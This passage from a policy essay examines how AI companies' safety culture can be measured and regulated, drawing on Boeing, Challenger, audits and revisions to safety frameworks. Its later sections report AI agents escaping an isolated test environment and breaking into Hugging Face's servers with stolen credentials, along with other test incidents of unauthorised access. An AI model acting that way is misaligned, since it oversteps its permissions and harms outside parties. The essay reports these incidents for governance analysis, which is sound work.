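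**Observation** doesn't depend on what people are willing to admit, but it takes a long time. The researchers who observed English intensive care units spent an average of about 48 hours in each. People may also behave better while someone is watching. At an AI company, an observer would mostly see people typing, so it may be more useful to sit in on launch approval meetings, or to compare the minutes of past meetings with the messages engineers sent each other at the time.

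**Reporting rates** are the hardest to interpret, because a rise can mean either that engineers noticed more unexpected results or that they reported a larger share of them. Suppose they reported 20 last year and 30 this year. If they reported 40 per cent of what they noticed in both years, the number they noticed rose from 50 to 75, which is worrying. If they noticed 50 in both years, the share they reported rose from 40 to 60 per cent, which is encouraging.

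An auditor could test how fully staff report faults by comparing their reports with a record that doesn't depend on anyone's candour, such as a monitoring system's automatic logs. The auditor could also plant faults and count how many of them engineers report. If engineers report eight out of 20 planted faults, they may be reporting roughly 40 per cent of the real ones, provided the planted faults are as easy to notice and as awkward to mention as the real ones. Staff who discovered the exercise might resent it as a trap, so managers would have to explain it in advance and not use it to judge individuals.

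These methods fail in different ways, so disagreements between them are informative. If almost everyone surveyed says they are happy to raise concerns, but nobody has used the reporting channel and several former employees say they were ignored, the auditor knows what to investigate next.

### Survey scores at American nuclear plants

Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) examined whether scores on safety culture surveys are related to safety. They compared survey answers from nearly 2,900 employees at 63 American nuclear sites, almost all of those in the country, with measures of each site's performance. Sites with better scores tended to perform better on several measures at around the same time, but scores were less consistently related to later performance.

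This is useful evidence that surveys measure something real, but it doesn't show that a regulator could judge a plant by its score. With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is statistically significant but accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation between sites. Even a correlation of 0.4 would leave 84 per cent unexplained, so many plants with good scores would perform worse than plants with poor scores.

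As with the surgical checklist, good results may have led to better survey answers instead of the reverse. The employees also had no strong reason to distort their answers for a research survey. If a poor score had led to extra inspections, managers might have encouraged more favourable answers, and the correlation might have disappeared.

Nuclear plants record events such as unplanned shutdowns in much the same way as one another. AI companies have no agreed performance measure of this kind that researchers could compare with survey scores.

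### What a published framework reveals

Researchers outside the companies often have only published documents to judge. For the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The overall score has four dimensions, one of which is governance. Risk culture is one of six parts of governance, alongside decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency.

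Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75 per cent. This gap was the largest among the four dimensions. Companies could therefore promise much better governance without waiting for new research, because some competitor had already made each promise.

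The gaps were especially large for the structures that Hopkins considers important. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and three other companies scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies wrote, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company whose engineers argue fiercely about safety would score badly if its framework didn't mention this. Another could score well by adding a paragraph about its "speak-up culture", which a communications department could write quickly. If a regulator used the culture score to decide whom to inspect, more companies would add such a paragraph.

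A framework is better evidence when it contains a commitment that somebody can later check. An auditor can check "Our chief risk officer can block a release", for example, by asking whether she has ever tried to block one and what happened. Most of the frameworks instead used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

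### Whether culture can be a safeguard

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives regulators a good reason to reject any claim by a company that its strong safety culture means it needs fewer formal controls. The paper adopts Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something an organisation can install, like an operating system. A filter that blocks dangerous requests does a specific job, and engineers can test how often it fails. A culture makes some actions seem normal and others unthinkable, but somebody still has to act, and somebody else has to let that action take effect.

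A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a senior one. Kroll and colleagues argue that this prevents an accident only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss, such as a late arrival, when safety requires it. Similarly, an AI engineer may feel safe telling a meeting that a model isn't ready. If the company hasn't decided in advance which objections stop a launch, her managers can welcome her objection and still launch the model.

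Kroll and colleagues' clearest case is the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers repeatedly warned that launching the space shuttle in cold weather was riskier, but their warnings did not determine the decision. Appointing an official critic may not help either. In experiments, a devil's advocate has had little effect when the rest of the team regarded the criticism as an exercise. Kroll and colleagues think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

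Their examples are disasters, chosen because something went wrong. Such cases can show how an organisation ignored good warnings, but not how often organisations ignore warnings that turn out to be mistaken. A company that let any engineer stop any launch might release very little, so it has to decide whose objections can stop one. A regulator can audit that decision much more easily than the company's culture.

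### Sending auditors inside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies as whole organisations, instead of testing one model at a time. The auditors would have access to confidential information, including governance records and interviews with staff. They would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour, and periodically assess things that change more slowly, including safety culture, in depth. They would also carry out extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

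The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the researchers recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

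The difference between the first two levels is large when the audit covers culture. An auditor who relies on the company's own survey is mostly checking that the results were calculated correctly. If auditors can choose whom to interview and read the records of past launches, they have some chance of finding out what happened to the people who objected.

Safety culture may change too quickly for occasional assessments. If a company doubles its staff in a year, half of its employees will have arrived since the last annual audit. Brundage and colleagues already want extra reviews after serious incidents. Rapid hiring, or the departure of several senior safety staff, could reasonably trigger one too.

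### Auditing the EU's seven indicators

The seven examples of a healthy risk culture in Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code differ greatly in how well an auditor with this kind of access could check them:

| Indicator | What an auditor could verify | What a company could stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | What leaders told staff, and whether they ever delayed a launch for safety | Speeches and all-staff emails |
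| Challenge to decisions | Recorded objections and what happened to them | A token critic whom everyone ignores |
| Incentives and independence | Pay, bonuses, reporting lines and who can dismiss risk staff | Little on paper, though informal pressure is hard to see |
| Staff surveys | The results, if the auditor runs the survey | Easy questions, coached answers and averages that hide a team |
| Use of reporting channels | How the company handled a sample of reports | A large number of trivial reports |
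| Annual notice of whistleblower policy | Whether staff received it | Nothing, but the notice proves very little |
| No retaliation | Contracts, dismissals and known complaints | A clean record because nobody dares to report |

The third indicator is the most useful because it is fairly easy to verify and likely to matter. If the people who assess a model's risks get a bonus when it launches on time, an auditor can find that in their contracts.

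An auditor could partly verify the fifth and seventh. A report that led to a changed safeguard is good evidence, and so is a dismissal soon after a complaint. The absence of either is hard to interpret. A company with no complaints of retaliation may treat its critics well or have frightened them into silence, so the auditor would need to speak to people who had left.

The first, second and fourth are the easiest to fake if the auditor accepts the company's own account. What leaders do when safety costs money reveals more than what they say, but an auditor can only judge this once they have faced such a decision. Until then, small signs can help. Kroll and colleagues mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". The name may have been a joke, but an auditor would have reason to ask her staff how she reacted to bad news.

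The Commission could use most of the list the way the Norwegian regulator came to use section 15, as a reason to ask executives difficult questions, and reserve penalties for things it can prove, such as withholding information. If it treated a poor survey result as a breach of the Code, companies would have good reason to stop asking their staff anything that might produce a poor result.

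## Whether a safety culture lasts under commercial pressure

A regulator that trusts a company's safety culture may let the company check more of its own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with Boeing for decades, and was slow to react when the people doing the checks came under commercial pressure.

### How Boeing came to check its own aircraft

The FAA has to approve every new airliner, but it has never employed enough engineers to examine each part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own staff to do much of the work on its behalf. The FAA once chose these engineers, and they reported to it. In 2009 Boeing joined a system under which it selected and managed them itself. Boeing decided their pay, although they were supposed to judge its designs as the FAA would.

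In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) trace the faults of the 737 MAX to competition with Airbus. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Engineers later gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and Boeing judged each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data set off MCAS on two aircraft. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

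In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported on the crashes. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey had therefore revealed the problem before the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and about two years before the first crash. The EU's Code now suggests staff surveys to AI companies.

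### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more say over which company employees could act on its behalf and allowed it to fine managers who interfered with them. Congress also ordered a panel of outside experts to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people and reported in February 2024.

Boeing's safety management system followed the FAA's guidance on paper, but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Many employees could not explain what the system was for, and some doubted that it would last. Boeing had reorganised its management to protect the authorised employees from interference, but managers could still retaliate against them through salary decisions or furlough rankings. The panel assessed Boeing against James Reason's components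 of a safety culture, which include a reporting culture and a just culture, and judged its attempts to build them inadequate and confusing.

A month before the report, a panel covering an unused exit had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted its bolts. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories and limited 737 MAX production to 38 a month. The limit was a well-chosen penalty because it made Boeing's output depend on its quality. By the autumn of 2025, the FAA had raised the limit to 42 and let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a task the FAA had taken over after the crashes. The FAA may have been right to relax these restrictions, but it was again relying on its impression that Boeing had improved.

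The expert panel had no comparable study of Boeing from the 1990s, so nobody can say how far the culture had declined or when. Flying also became much safer during the decades of delegation. The case shows that a regulator can miss a serious weakness in a company it has trusted for years, but it doesn't show how often delegation fails.

### How people get used to a danger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of such decline the *normalisation of deviance*. People depart from a safety standard, nothing goes wrong, and after enough repetitions they regard the departure as normal. She developed the idea in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. NASA and its contractor had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until engineers who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove it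 was unsafe.

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger*'s last flight. If every flight had a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been about 38 per cent.

The managers in Vaughan's account believed the launch was safe. This is a problem for regulators, because fines are much less likely to deter people who have stopped seeing a risk than people who knowingly weigh it against the profit.

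Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in past disasters and argue that all four are present in AI companies:

| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's delayed launch schedule put the burden of proof on those who urged caution | Competition makes safety tests look like an obstacle to release |
| False assurance from success | Earlier shuttles had returned despite damaged seals | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer |
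| Structural secrecy, where the division of labour keeps information from those who need it | Workarounds at Three Mile Island never reached people with the authority to act | Safety researchers' findings may not reach those who decide on a launch |
| Weak independent oversight | Boeing's staff did the FAA's checks | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks |

They accept that this is an analogy, not proof. Researchers resigning and companies revising their frameworks would be consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations that are learning. AI developers also talk about catastrophic risk far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. And the three cases can't show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid disaster.

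Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish learning from normalisation. Companies that are learning would revise their safety rules when they discover something about safety, whereas under normalisation they would revise them when a competitor moves ahead, and the rules would become more permissive over time.

### Promises kept and promises changed

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores their public record against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, all scored at least 60 per cent. Nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, and many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

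*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing their models' weights. Customers can see a watermark but not a company's internal security, so companies may have concentrated on the promises that others could check. But companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so a study based on public information can underrate it.

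In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By Barkett and colleagues' test, this looks like a response to competition. It does not look much like Vaughan's unnoticed drift, because Anthropic knew it was loosening the rule and explained why. A company can deliberately abandon a safety standard while its staff remain aware of the danger.

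The smaller changes were harder to notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and traced what happened to each commitment. It then checked whether a reader would have learned about each change from the company's own account of the revision.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, and if these are counted as changes, the share falls to a little under half.

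Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes and gave no hint of 30 per cent. They also disclosed weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with one of "substantially accelerating" it.

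Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions, but not for the one that dropped the pause. That revision made 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic's account of the changes did not clearly identify 58 of them, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

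Zhu's figures are approximate. AI models from Anthropic helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models disagreed with Zhu fairly often about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, but less often about the change's direction. Whoever wrote the summary may also have left out a change by mistake. Even so, an auditor who reads only the current version of a framework will miss any commitment that the company deleted without announcing it.

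### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had directed them to do so. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", published technical and independent reports, and said it was strengthening its safeguards.

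California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He blamed the breach on a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

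Bonta's claim needs evidence beyond the breach itself, or it is as circular as the Norwegian regulator's accident reports. A badly configured test could have several causes, including inexperience with a new kind of model. The court may learn more if it sees internal messages that show whether anyone warned about the test environment and how managers responded.

Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for caution, had similar failures. Its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Angela Zhang, a law professor, writes in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times) that investigations blamed miscommunication between Anthropic and its testing partner and failures to set up the test environments securely. A company can make ordinary organisational mistakes like these even if its staff care deeply about safety.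 OpenAI also had failures, despite its top score for keeping its White House commitments.

### David Robinson's argument

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and led the writing of the safety reports released with new models. After resigning, he argued in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, People Matters reports.

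He mainly criticises *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and improving its safeguards as problems appear. In an interview WBOI published as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said this had worked well for chatbots. A chatbot's mistake usually harms few people before the company fixes it, but an agent that can break into other companies' computers may do serious damage with its first mistake. He wants AI companies to plan as nuclear plants and airports do, so that a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box cannot cause a disaster alone.

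OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson sees some use for law, and said in the interview that government could make redundancy an expectation. A regulator could also inspect most of what he proposes, such as a second barrier around a test environment or a second person who must approve a change. These safeguards would protect the public even when the culture failed.

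When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of a safety team at OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that his team had been promised a fifth of the company's computing power but was "struggling for compute". The team that dealt with catastrophic risks then lost two leaders within about a year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI said it had moved responsibility for governance to a committee with rotating leadership, to balance experience with fresh perspectives.

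Similar complaints from people who left at different times are better evidence than one essay. But dissatisfied employees are more likely to resign and write about it than contented ones. Their departures may also cause some of the decline they describe, because each departure leaves fewer employees willing to object.

### Pauses that nobody ordered

Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Both decisions presumably cost money, and no regulator had ordered them. They are better evidence of a working safety norm than an executive's speech, because a company that cared only about speed would have been tempted to explain away the test results.

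But these decisions followed a public scandal and came while regulators were investigating, so fear of the consequences may explain them just as well as concern for safety. The two motives will look the same until the attention fades. Boeing also improved its procedures after the crashes, but the expert panel found the weaknesses several years later.

The disclosures are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their agents' attacks, and outsiders would know much less without those accounts, but the affected companies might have gone public anyway. A detailed report about a near miss that nobody outside the AI company could have discovered would be more convincing.

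Employees can resist commercial pressure too. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that staff who object, resign or speak publicly have achieved a lot with little effort, partly because companies fear losing talented people. However, employees don't always use this power for safety. In 2023, OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 95 per cent of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Whatever the merits of the dispute, the letter helped to defeat the board.

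### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The three wrote an open letter to the company's safety committees, saying they feared the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking up. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said managers told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR but gave no details. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

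OpenAI denied this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and a serious breach of trust. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may not know either. That uncertainty could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate. A just culture requires staff to know roughly where acceptable behaviour ends. An engineer who knows only that a colleague talked to an evaluator and then lost his job may decide to say less to evaluators.

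SB 53 may not protect employees who answer an outside evaluator's questions honestly. It protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to particular people inside the company, and an evaluator such as METR does not clearly belong to either group. A legislature that wants evaluators to learn what is happening inside AI companies could extend the protection to honest answers to their questions.

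### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a copy of a Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can remove narrowly defined details, but METR can publicly dispute the removal.

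Other evaluators review less and have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, for example, and needs the company's approval to publish. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

This arrangement partly reverses Boeing's. Boeing's authorised employees acted for the regulator, but their managers worked for Boeing. METR's staff work inside Anthropic but answer to METR, so they are freer to report bad news. They could also notice slow changes that an annual audit would miss, such as engineers gradually ceasing to investigate a type of warning.

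The company still chooses its evaluators, and it can presumably end a voluntary arrangement. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. Evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may also come to see problems the way their hosts do, as mine inspectors in New South Wales sometimes did. Rotating the staff would reduce this risk, but some knowledge would be lost.

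According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed that the EU put its own safety teams inside AI companies. A company could not choose these evaluators or send them away, but its engineers might be more guarded with people who work for an authority that can fine the company.

### The first year of the new laws

The European Commission's AI Office sent leading developers its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office contacted the two companies about attacks by their agents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.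 Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has published this summary, yet many had not done so before the AI Office could punish them, so even an easily checked duty seems to need enforcement.

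The California Attorney General's office said in October that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). News reports of the suit against OpenAI describe claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, not breaches of SB 53. The breach of Hugging Face may have fallen outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to monitoring for this kind of attack during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

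Zhu found no sign that companies explained their revisions better after SB 53 began requiring them to publish a justification. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of material changes in the three revisions before January 2026, and 67 per cent in the five after. With so few revisions, the increase means little. A company can also satisfy the law by explaining why it changed its framework without listing what it changed.

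The available evidence can't show whether companies with a stronger safety culture comply better. The new laws cover perhaps a dozen developers, and with 12 companies even a correlation of 0.5 between culture and compliance would not be statistically significant. Nobody has a reliable measure of either. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. A count of known failures could also make the most open companies look the worst, as with workplace injuries.

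### Whether binding rules protect careful companies

Competition could wear down a good culture even if every executive wanted to keep it. Suppose two AI developers share a market worth $20 billion in profit. If one spends three months on extra tests while the other skips them, the careful one earns $6 billion and its rival $14 billion. Otherwise they split the market equally. Each company that skips the tests also raises the risk of an accident, and the public backlash would cost both companies an average of $2 billion. The table shows what one company can expect, in billions of dollars:

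| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 4 |
| Company skips the tests | 12 | 6 |

A company earns $2 billion more by skipping testing, whether or not its rival tests. But if both skip it, each earns $6 billion instead of the $10 billion it would have earned if both had tested. A law that made skipping cost each company more than $2 billion would leave both better off, so a careful company has a selfish reason to want one.

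Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in 2024 that without hard constraints, companies can easily persuade themselves that they must cut tests short to keep up with rivals (Mint, *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*). Anthropic's decision to make a pause depend on its lead over competitors fits his argument well.

But the current laws provide little of this protection. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not change any choice in the table. More importantly, SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, so it can penalise a careful company for breaking a promise that its rival never made. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. It cited competition, and there is no evidence that legal liability played a part, but the law did nothing to discourage the change beyond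 requiring Anthropic to justify it.

A rule protects careful companies only if every company has to meet the same requirements. Requiring a minimum set of tests before release would do this, but the tests would need frequent revision, and companies might do only the minimum. The regulator could also require companies to get outside approval before weakening an existing commitment.

Zhang hopes that investors will supply some of the missing pressure once AI companies sell shares to the public, since accidents and lawsuits could destroy the value of those shares. She suggests independent audits of safety controls, modelled on the audits of financial controls that American law has required since the Enron scandal. Boeing's record is a reason to doubt that investors alone are enough, because it was a listed company throughout the development of the 737 MAX. But Boeing had no equivalent audit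 of its safety controls, so its failure is little evidence of whether such audits would work.

### Who writes the rules

The companies that would benefit from a common rule are also in a position to write it. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, Europe director of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". He thinks many of their fears are genuine. But OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with cheaper, often Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and strict rules for such models would help the two companies commercially. The governance researcher Kristy Loke finds the timing of their calls to slow down "very suspicious".

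A company's motives are hard to establish, so it is more useful to ask how a proposed rule would affect the company proposing it. OpenAI's request to California would cover the type of failure OpenAI had just had, which counts against the charge. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill is harder to defend. Wiblin criticises it for overriding most of the state laws and for making it extremely difficult for the federal government to halt dangerous training. He acknowledges that Anthropic had reason to fear that a hostile administration would abuse the power to halt training. The company has said it will rewrite the part that overrides the states.

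Boeing's lobbying before the 737 MAX crashes is also a warning. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the company had pushed for a law that made it harder for the FAA to take delegated work back from manufacturers. Congress passed the law in 2018, a few weeks before the first crash. Boeing could sincerely argue that its engineers understood its aircraft better than any official did, and it was probably right. AI developers now understand their systems better than officials do, so they can make the same argument.

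Regulators can use that expertise without giving companies the final decision. Martino Lena points out that the AI Office judges compliance partly by the providers' own criteria, including how much testing is enough. She proposes a public list of such choices, so outsiders can see where companies differ. A regulator could go further and let companies design the tests, but decide for itself which results should stop a release.
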